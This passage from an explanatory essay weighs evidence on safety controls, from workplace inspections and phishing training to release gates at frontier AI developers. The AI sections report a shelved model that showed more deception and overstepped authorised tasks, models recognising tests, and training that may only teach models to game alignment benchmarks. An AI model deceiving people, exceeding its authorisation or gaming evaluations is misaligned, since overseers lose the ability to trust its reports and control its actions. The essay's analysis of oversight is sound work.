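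Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained why simpler comparisons mislead. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injury rates also usually fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes. Inspectors also make firms keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection while actual injuries fall. The researchers therefore counted workers' compensation claims instead of the injuries in firms' own logs. An AI developer that improves its incident reporting could likewise seem to become more dangerous.

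The title reports "no detectable job loss", and large job losses are unlikely, since inspections raised employment by an estimated 2.7%, with a range from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. But the range for sales runs from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so inspections could have reduced firms' sales substantially without the study detecting it.

The same researchers later studied a federal inspection programme that chose workplaces by lottery. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the work, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction over five years. The periods differ, and the earlier figure did not adjust for the 24% of unselected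 workplaces that inspectors later visited.

An inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries by the first estimate or 2.4 by the second, so the agency spent between about $1,400 and $4,250 per injury prevented. This doesn't include what employers spent on repairs and new equipment. Neither trial measured the effect of the threat of inspection, because firms in both groups knew that inspectors might come. The programmes may therefore prevent more injuries than the visits alone do.

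A large trial of phishing training had a less encouraging result. Phishing e-mails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff harmless imitations, which are also seeded faults, and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly campaigns. The organisation randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, which saw only an error message after clicking. On average, the share of staff who clicked was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group.

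The trial needed a control group because the choice of e-mail affected click rates much more than the training did. About 31% of recipients clicked on a message about vacation policy, but fewer than 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. An employer that sent the first message in January and the second in June could report a large drop in clicks even if its training had taught staff nothing. More than half of the training sessions in the trial ended within ten seconds. Everyone also had to take annual security training, so the trial measured only what the extra training pages added.

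Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, and training reduced the odds of clicking by a similar 9.5%. Levine and colleagues considered the inspections worthwhile, but Ho and colleagues concluded that the training was unlikely to offer much practical value.

Both judgements can be right. Every injury prevented is worth something, but preventing some clicks may not stop an attacker who needs only one. Suppose 10% of staff click on a phishing e-mail, and training reduces this to 8.3%. If an attacker writes to ten people, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 65% to 58%. With 100 recipients, somebody will almost certainly click with or without the training.

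### Comparing exempt companies with others

Governments rarely assign rules at random, but a rule that covers only some companies can allow a similar comparison, known as a natural experiment. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to report on the effectiveness of their internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on these controls, but many smaller ones are exempt.

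*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. The estimate is based on a comparison of audit fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies, according to the legal blog freewritings.law (2018). However, some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls worked and did not fix the weaknesses, which reduced operating performance by an estimated $719 million. The failure to disclose these weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

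The $719 million is a better measure of what the economy lost than the two losses combined, and it is nearly twice the savings in fees. The combined losses are more than four times the savings, but that total overstates the case against the exemption. Investors who buy before a delayed fall in a share price pay too much, but those who sell to them gain.

The savings figure also includes only audit fees, not the staff time companies spend on audits. GAO, which audits US government programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that these internal costs are difficult to isolate and that compliance is proportionally more burdensome for smaller companies. If the exemption also saved companies more than $331 million in staff time over the eight years, it was worth having even by this measure.

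Natural experiments are less trustworthy than lotteries because the groups can differ in other ways. Exempt companies are smaller, and the researchers had to estimate weaknesses that nobody had reported. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* offers some evidence on the other side, from companies worth less than $150 million. When the unaudited ones first had to report on their own controls, their risk of serious misstatements fell more than that of the companies with audited controls. However, the audited companies had come under the rules earlier and may have had less room to improve.

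The EU has postponed its high-risk AI rules to December 2027, which might allow a similar study comparing products launched just before and just after that date. But companies can launch early to escape the rules, and those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to do so.

### Near misses and logged blocks

Counting the blocks in a control's log can greatly overstate how many failures it prevented, because the log includes false alarms. In the coding firm's accounts, the classifier stops about two dangerous actions a year and about 1,000 harmless ones. A manager who counted every block as a €20,000 disaster averted would credit the classifier with saving about €20 million a year, more than 500 times the €35,600 it actually saves.

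Logs from other fields have similar problems. Early in the phishing trial, Microsoft's security software opened some of the links automatically, and the researchers had to remove these clicks from the data. At the airport, screeners rejected many bags because of liquids or electronics, and the system kept only totals, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate how often screeners raised false alarms.

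A correct block doesn't always prevent a disaster, because another control might have stopped the command or the command might have failed. The coding firm could check by running suspicious blocked commands in a disposable copy of its system. Suppose it does this for five years and finds nine that would have destroyed data. If the classifier catches 89% of such commands in tests with planted faults, the agent probably attempted about ten, and one got through. Because nine is a small number, the long-run average could be anywhere from about four to 17 such blocks in five years.

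A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a case in which a model under test set off a security alert but did no damage. One near miss can reveal a danger nobody had considered, but it can't show how common that danger is. A rising number of near misses may mean that the work has become more dangerous or, as with the injury logs, that people have become better at reporting.

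### What a clean record can support

Sometimes the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet. If each trial fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as a check on reports of operations without complications.

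To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At 100,000 actions a year, the coding firm would need three years without a failure. Even then, it could conclude only that it should expect less than one failure a year.

AI safety tests are usually much smaller. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give one in every 174. A model that answers 1 in 1,000 prompts harmfully has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers in a 313-prompt test. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer.

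The rule of three also requires trials that resemble real use and don't repeat one another. Running the same 300 prompts 1,000 times does not amount to 300,000 independent trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test. If the coding firm replaces the model behind its agent, the agent's old record may no longer apply.

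A clean record is even weaker evidence about the danger when a strong control is in place. Three clean years suggest that at most about one dangerous action a year gets past the control. If the classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions, the agent could still be attempting nine a year, with the classifier stopping eight.

Comparing failure rates with and without a control takes far more data. Suppose a control halves a yearly failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 47,000 system-years in each group. If the control reduced failures by only 10%, each group would need about 1.5 million. Both figures come from the approximation 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ is the yearly failure rate without the control and p₂ the rate with it.

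The numbers are so large because the trial's evidence comes only from failures, which are rare. With 47,000 system-years in each group, a researcher would expect about 47 failures without the control and half as many with it. A company with 1,000 systems, half of them with the control, would need 94 years to collect that much data. A supplier of coding agents with 94,000 customers could collect it in one year, if it were willing to withhold the control from half of them.

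### Deciding without enough data

A trial that is too small will usually find no significant benefit even if the control works. With 5,000 system-years in each group, the researcher would expect about five failures without the control and two or three with it, and would have less than a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A manager who took a non-significant result as proof that the control was useless might abolish it, even though it halves failures.

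A study is good evidence that a control does little only if its data rule out a large benefit. The phishing trial was large enough to show that training reduced the odds of clicking by between 5% and 14%, so it is good evidence that this kind of training does little. The Ontario study of surgical checklists found no significant benefit, but its data couldn't rule out that the checklist had prevented a fifth of the deaths.

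Limited data can still settle some decisions. Suppose the coding firm had run its agent for three years with no checks and no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure a year. If a failure costs €20,000, even a perfect control would be worth no more than about €20,000 a year, so the firm can reject the engineer's €50,000 reviews. It can't tell from the same record whether the €3,000 classifier is worthwhile, because the classifier would pay for itself if the agent took one dangerous action every six years. If a failure costs €1 million, the firm can't rule out either control.

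Decisions that remain open need a realistic estimate rather than a deliberately pessimistic bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises using all the available information, including what people knew before the trials began. Suppose similar firms without a classifier had two losses in a combined ten years of operation. Adding the coding firm's three years without a loss gives two losses in 13 years, or one every six and a half years. If each loss cost €20,000, the classifier would save about €2,700 a year, slightly less than it costs. If each loss cost €1 million, it would save about €137,000 a year.

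*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimistic bounds can also distort comparisons. Suppose an old filter missed 15 of 3,000 planted faults, an estimated miss rate of 0.5%, and a new one missed none of 300. The rule of three gives the new filter an upper bound of 1%, which makes it look twice as bad when compared with the old filter's estimate. A fair comparison would use the same kind of estimate for both.

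A firm can also learn more while it decides. If it is introducing a control one team at a time, it can choose the order at random, which costs almost nothing and allows a fair comparison between teams with and without the control until the last team has it. Real failures will usually be too rare to compare, so the firm will need to count something more common that is closely related to the harm, though that relationship can be uncertain. The phishing trial, for example, counted clicks, and nobody knows how many of them would have led to a break-in if the e-mails had been real.

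## Safety gates at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, must judge whether a model is safe enough without data on the catastrophes they most want to prevent, because none has happened yet. They make that judgement at a release gate, a test or review that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved a finished model and Anthropic postponed training its next one, both for safety reasons.

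### How a release gate works

A developer first runs two kinds of test on a model. Capability tests measure what the model can do, for example, whether it could carry out weeks of research alone. Alignment tests examine how it tends to behave, for example, whether it deceives people or does things nobody authorised. The developer compares the results with thresholds it set in advance, and a model that crosses one needs stricter safeguards or is delayed.

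The developer then writes a risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) is a safety case with eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a pervasive flaw the company didn't know about. These claims are layers of defence, but they could fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several claims at once.

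Outsiders may review the evidence next. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, fix it or wait, and METR has no legal power to stop a release.

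Anthropic argues in its risk report that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. A safety gate only at public release would therefore come too late for most of that risk, and Anthropic also reviews models before it uses them internally.

### Two models held back

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November,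 so customers probably waited two to six extra weeks for an upgrade.

Anthropic's gate came earlier, before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the November explanation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time", so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

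Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both companies had reported earlier in the autumn that they slowed another stage of training, reinforcement learning, after a series of incidents with misaligned models.

### What a six-week delay achieves

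The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates how better AI systems help researchers build still better ones, and uses the simulation to estimate when AI will reach various milestones. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

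The estimate is low because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods with the models they already have, and use those methods in the postponed training run. They lose only the help the new model would have given them in the meantime. If that help would have made research 6% faster, for example, they would lose about two and a half days of progress over a 42-day delay.

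A waiting period has a larger effect because it repeats for every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

| Wait before each new model can assist research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
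|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. The estimates are uncertain and assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI is speeding up research. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide "even an extra year or two", far more than either wait would.

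But Anthropic said it delayed for six weeks to improve security and alignment, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. A two-day postponement would be a poor result if the aim were to slow AI, but it has no bearing on whether somebody steals the weights.

Anthropic could also have improved its security while training the model, so the delay adds protection only for the weeks when the new model would otherwise have had the old security. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10% with the old security and 5% with the new. Waiting six weeks then lowers the chance of theft by 5 × 6/52, or roughly 0.6, percentage points. On those invented figures, the delay is worthwhile if a theft would do at least 170 times as much damage as the delay. The true benefit may be smaller, because a model six weeks into pretraining is unfinished and less useful to a thief, or larger, because security work can easily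 fall behind when nothing depends on finishing it. The case for waiting may be stronger for alignment, if some flaws are easier to prevent before training than to remove afterwards.

It is also hard to tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although Amodei announced other things at the same time. A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back very little, which makes it easier to justify but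 less of a sacrifice.

The delay does almost nothing to slow AI down, but it is probably worth having as a security measure, provided that Anthropic finishes the work before training starts. Outside evaluators with enough access could check that in January.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Much of the evidence behind these decisions is secret, which makes the gates opaque to outsiders even when the company understands them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much difference that secrecy can make.

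In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

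A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. If the July models were safe because they couldn't do enough damage, the report gives little reassurance about a model that can. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had far more access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it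 would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently, but outsiders can't see the redacted evidence to check.

Secrecy also obscured how close Anthropic was to one of its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two.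 It added only in the private version that exceeding two seemed plausible, so readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

There is a good case for withholding some of this. Anthropic said the redactions in the November assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If rivals learned which methods were speeding up its research, they could copy them, and the race might become more dangerous. Details of security or monitoring measures could help someone get around them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which reason applies to a particular missing paragraph.

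One remedy is to show outside reviewers everything and let them publish their conclusions. METR (2026) received the unredacted text for an earlier review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The article also says Anthropic no longer had a veto over the publication of their risk analyses. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR's November assessment includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

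With this arrangement, the public has to trust one small organisation that needs the company's cooperation to do its work. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. Giving a second team the same access would at least show whether experts who have seen the evidence agree, without giving competitors any of it.

### Claims that tests cannot settle

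Full access doesn't help if no available test could settle the question. *Position* argues that rules already demand conclusions that behavioural tests can't support. These tests record what a model did in certain situations, but a developer has to make claims about what the model could do, and what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend from earlier models and a little additional information from Anthropic. This expert estimate may well have been correct, but the test did not establish it.

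Alignment is even harder to test. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. Models can also recognise many tests, and even a long run without a failure is weak evidence that very rare failures won't occur.

Tests are much better at revealing problems than at proving there are none. OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without a complete theory of alignment because the model had done badly in testing. OpenAI would have learned less from a good result. A gate can therefore be useful even if it can't verify that a model is safe, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

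### Too much governance or too little

Amodei (2026) wants to make some of these practices compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with access similar to employees'. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei opposes a pause in AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

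David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. Amodei acknowledged in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn this accusation.

There are reasons to take the charge of regulatory capture seriously. Anthropic already does several of the things it wants the law to require, so a new law might cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Compliance also has fixed costs, which are hardest on small firms. But according to passages in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. A company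 trying to capture its regulator would probably want the opposite on both points. The plan's waiting period would also be expensive for Anthropic whenever it had a new model much better than its old one.

Others think the present checks are far too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of METR with bank regulators. Bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't. Karpf doesn't believe the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

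Lifland nevertheless supports Amodei's risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small without a halt. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. A 90-day wait will seem wasteful to someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, but only a small first step to someone who shares Lifland's view.

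They also differ on whether anyone can apply such rules well. Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions about blocking a model. Lifland doubts that contested judgement calls can be avoided while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still prefer that the government make them rather than the companies.

### Burdensome and weak at once

Safety rules can be burdensome and still provide little assurance. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If they aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. This sounds strict and would require a lot of paperwork, but according to Westover, nobody knows how to make a compelling case that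 a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would then go on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

A safety gate's burden depends on the work and delay it requires, but its protection depends on whether it can detect and stop a dangerous model. Suppose a developer builds ten models, one of which is dangerous, and a gate delays each by four weeks but has only a 30% chance of catching the dangerous one. The developer loses 40 weeks in total, and the dangerous model still has a 70% chance of getting through. If a regulator then adds a second round of tests that misses the same problems, the delay doubles to 80 weeks and the chance stays at 70%. Critics could fault this process for too much governance because of the delay, or for too little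 because of the remaining risk.

Some proposals would avoid these judgements by setting a simpler limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that companies could game such a limit, though less easily than a safety case, because it is a concrete number. The paper supports the proposal but prefers other measures, such as a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A perplexity limit might take less work to check than a 186-page report, but it would also hold back harmless models whose perplexity fell below the limit.

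## Removing, tiering and automating controls

An organisation with too many controls can drop some, reserve the most demanding ones for its riskiest work, or automate more of the checking. Each option can save a great deal of effort, but it can also remove protection by mistake.

### A removal procedure

Researchers who study safety clutter have given advice on removing it, but not a complete procedure. The sequence below is untested as a whole. It combines what Rae told Safety Labs by Slice with steps inferred from how controls accumulate and how testers measure them.

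| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. List each control with its purpose, owner and recurring cost | Inferred |
| 2. Ask the people who do the work which control they would drop first | Rae |
| 3. Ask the regulator or customer whether they really require it | Rae |
| 4. Name the failure the control should catch | Inferred |
| 5. Test whether it catches that failure | Controlled trials from Rae and his co-authors, planted faults inferred |
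| 6. Merge, redesign or drop it | Inferred |
| 7. Record the reason | Inferred |
| 8. Set a date to check for harm | Inferred |

For the second step, Rae suggests asking workers to name "the stupidest thing" they have to do. Asking for general comments works less well, because workers have good reason to tell a safety manager that they support everything. Asking outsiders what they require can be just as revealing. Rae describes companies where staff believe the firm once lost a court case because it lacked some form, although nobody who works there took part in any such case.

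Suppose the coding firm reviews the three measures it added after its agent installed a malicious package. It plants 50 harmless imitations of such packages and gets these (invented) results:

| Control | Staff time a year | Cost at €60 an hour | Planted packages caught | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every file change | 104 hours | €6,250 | 0 of 50 | Drop |
| Second approval log | 21 hours | €1,250 | Not meant to catch any | Merge with the first log |
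| Twelve-question checklist | 50 hours | €3,000 | 10 of 50 | Replace with a scan of the package's contents |

By the rule of three, a score of 0 out of 50 means the file approvals probably catch fewer than 6% of such packages. But they might catch other problems, such as an edit that breaks the firm's website. Before dropping the approvals, the firm should find out what else people rely on them for, and test that too.

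Rae warns that activities a company strips out will come straight back if the pressures that produced them remain. If a manager wants to restore the file approvals after the next incident, the written reason will at least show that the approvals missed all 50 packages. A few months without a loss prove little, so on the date set for checking, the firm should repeat the planted test and look at near misses.

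His group's trials failed to persuade companies to drop anything, so Rae puts more hope in stopping them from adding useless controls. He thinks accident investigators should report what happened and what problem needs solving, but not recommend solutions, because one accident is poor evidence of what would prevent others. The company would then compare and try out solutions as it does for any other change.

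### Light and heavy tracks

A firm can also keep a control but apply it only where it is worth the time and money. The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose, and counts software for screening job applicants as high-risk. FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets the security of cloud services, has four classes, from an entry-level Class A to a Class D for the most demanding uses. FedRAMP (2026) presents them as a way for providers to add assurance as agencies become more interested in a product. The coding firm could sort its agent's tasks by access, with lighter controls for editing test files and stricter ones for anything that touches customer data.

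Burnham's *Balance AI innovation and risk with 'minimum viable governance'* describes a more general proposal by Jennifer Jewer and Nadège Levallet, who work with an MIT research centre. Minimum viable governance is the least governance that manages risk effectively and still leaves an organisation free to pursue opportunities. Controls above a "ceiling" create bottlenecks and lead staff to use unauthorised AI tools, and nobody is accountable for the AI's decisions when governance falls below a "floor". Jewer and Levallet favour safeguards built into the AI platform, such as automatic logging and masking of sensitive data, over separate approvals. They also want organisations to have governance structures they can retire quickly, use a single process across legal, risk and purchasing staff, and routinely count slowness as a risk.

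The evidence for this is thin. Organisations that were good at an earlier version of the idea, "minimum viable policy", halved the time they took to make complex decisions and found new opportunities at three times the rate of others. But those organisations chose their own practices, and the figures measure speed rather than failures. To apply the definition, an organisation must also already know how much governance manages its risks effectively, which is the hard part.

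Heavy tracks can become heavier than anyone intended when several laws apply to the same product. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups about the AI Act. N26, a bank, put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German rules on banks' risk management at about 90%. Tiplu, a medical software company, asked that its existing inspectors add the AI requirements to their checklist to avoid a separate assessment.

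This is an argument for merging controls, not dropping them, and Hacker and colleagues define simplification as clarification rather than deregulation. The 90% is one company's estimate, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study. The Act might also add most in the other 10%, for example on bias in lending decisions.

The main weaknesses of tiers are loopholes and misclassification, which were among the themes of the interviews. If a low-risk label lets a project skip months of review, its managers have a strong reason to choose that label. The company described earlier, with 80 routine and 20 ambitious AI projects, could expect 1.8 serious failures a year if it reviewed only the ambitious ones. If managers label half of the ambitious projects low-risk, the figure rises to 2.3, though the company can still truthfully report that it reviewed every project labelled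 high-risk.

Random checks of the light track would help catch projects that managers had mislabelled. If the company checked nine of its 90 supposedly low-risk projects, it would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the ten mislabelled ones. The EU's register of systems that providers judge exempt from the high-risk rules makes similar checks possible.

Making a false label useless is better still. If the coding firm's light track gives the agent no password for the customer database, the agent can't do a risky task that needs the database, even if an engineer mislabels it. A label based on access is also harder to dispute than a manager's opinion of the risk.

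### Expiry dates and the burden of proof

A control with an expiry date lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it, so nobody has to argue for its removal. FedRAMP has used expiry dates for approvals, limiting those from its first automated pilot to 12 months.

Automatic expiry is risky for controls against rare, severe failures. A control that prevents one disaster in 20 years will probably have prevented nothing by its first renewal, and a busy manager may let it lapse. The expiry date of such a control should trigger a review, with the control staying in force until somebody decides whether to keep it. Reviews also take time. Spending two days a year reviewing each of 30 controls, at €480 a day, would cost the coding firm €28,800 a year, far more than some of the controls cost. It could review cheap controls every few years and expensive ones annually.

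Rae argues that companies should make it harder to add a safety activity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes one. For existing controls, it makes sense for the burden to depend on the possible loss. The control's owner should have to justify keeping it if a mistake would do little damage and be easy to reverse. If a mistake could kill someone or close the firm, whoever wants to remove the control should have to show that the remaining ones cover the danger.

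The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Few firms could run a trial large enough to detect a change in rare failures, so if a firm demands one, the side that has to provide it will usually lose. Both sides can realistically show how many planted faults a control catches, what it costs, and which other controls catch the same faults.

### Automated evidence at FedRAMP

Under FedRAMP's traditional process, cloud providers described their security practices at length in writing, and assessors checked them once a year. FedRAMP's 20x programme, announced in March 2025, uses "Key Security Indicators" that software can check repeatedly. For example, a provider supplies configuration data and a continuous monitoring feed instead of writing pages about how it installs security updates (FedTech, 2026). The goal is to automate the checks for more than 80% of requirements.

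Approvals have become much faster. In late 2024, the final stage took more than a year and sometimes almost two, according to FedRAMP (2025). FedTech reported in February 2026 that companies in the 20x pilots had been approved in under two months, and FedRAMP aims for 30 days from submission.

However, automation explains little of the early improvement. GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, said that reforms including 20x had cut the time to about five weeks, but FedRAMP's July 2025 update gave that figure for reviews on the older path. In the fiscal year ending that September, the older path produced 131 approvals and 20x produced 13. FedRAMP had sped up the older path by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and narrowing the final review. Reviewers now made sure that agencies had enough information to judge the risk, and no longer tried to eliminate all risk themselves.

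The narrower review leaves more of the work to agencies, which may not do it. ProPublica reports that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews, and GAO found that four agencies had fully implemented three key cloud security practices for only three of eight systems. Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP was now little more than a rubber stamp. A GSA spokesperson replied that it had strengthened its oversight. Cloud companies also pay the outside assessors who check them, although GSA denies that this creates an inherent conflict of interest.

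The older FedRAMP process was not rigorous either, and could be slow and burdensome without settling whether a service was secure. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, Dudley and Burke (2026) investigated the approval of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. Reviewers spent years asking how the service protected data, and in late 2024 they still could not vouch for its security. FedRAMP approved it anyway, partly because it lacked the resources to continue the review. Microsoft says it stands by its products.

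Automated evidence has its own weaknesses. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that submissions in the first pilot ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". In the second pilot, FedRAMP found that assessors were unsure how deeply to test. Somebody has to read the code that performs each check, because a faulty check can report success every day without examining anything. FedRAMP found that its own reviews went faster when assessors had read this code.

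Building the new system also took time. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that more than 17 months passed between the announcement and the first Class A certification. By November 2026, there were seven Class A certifications, the AI company Perplexity had the first Class C certification under the full rules, and nearly 100 other products had started the process. These numbers reflect the burden on providers. To find out whether protection has improved, FedRAMP would need to compare security incidents at services approved through each path, or plant faults and see which path's checks detect them.

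### Cheaper proofs

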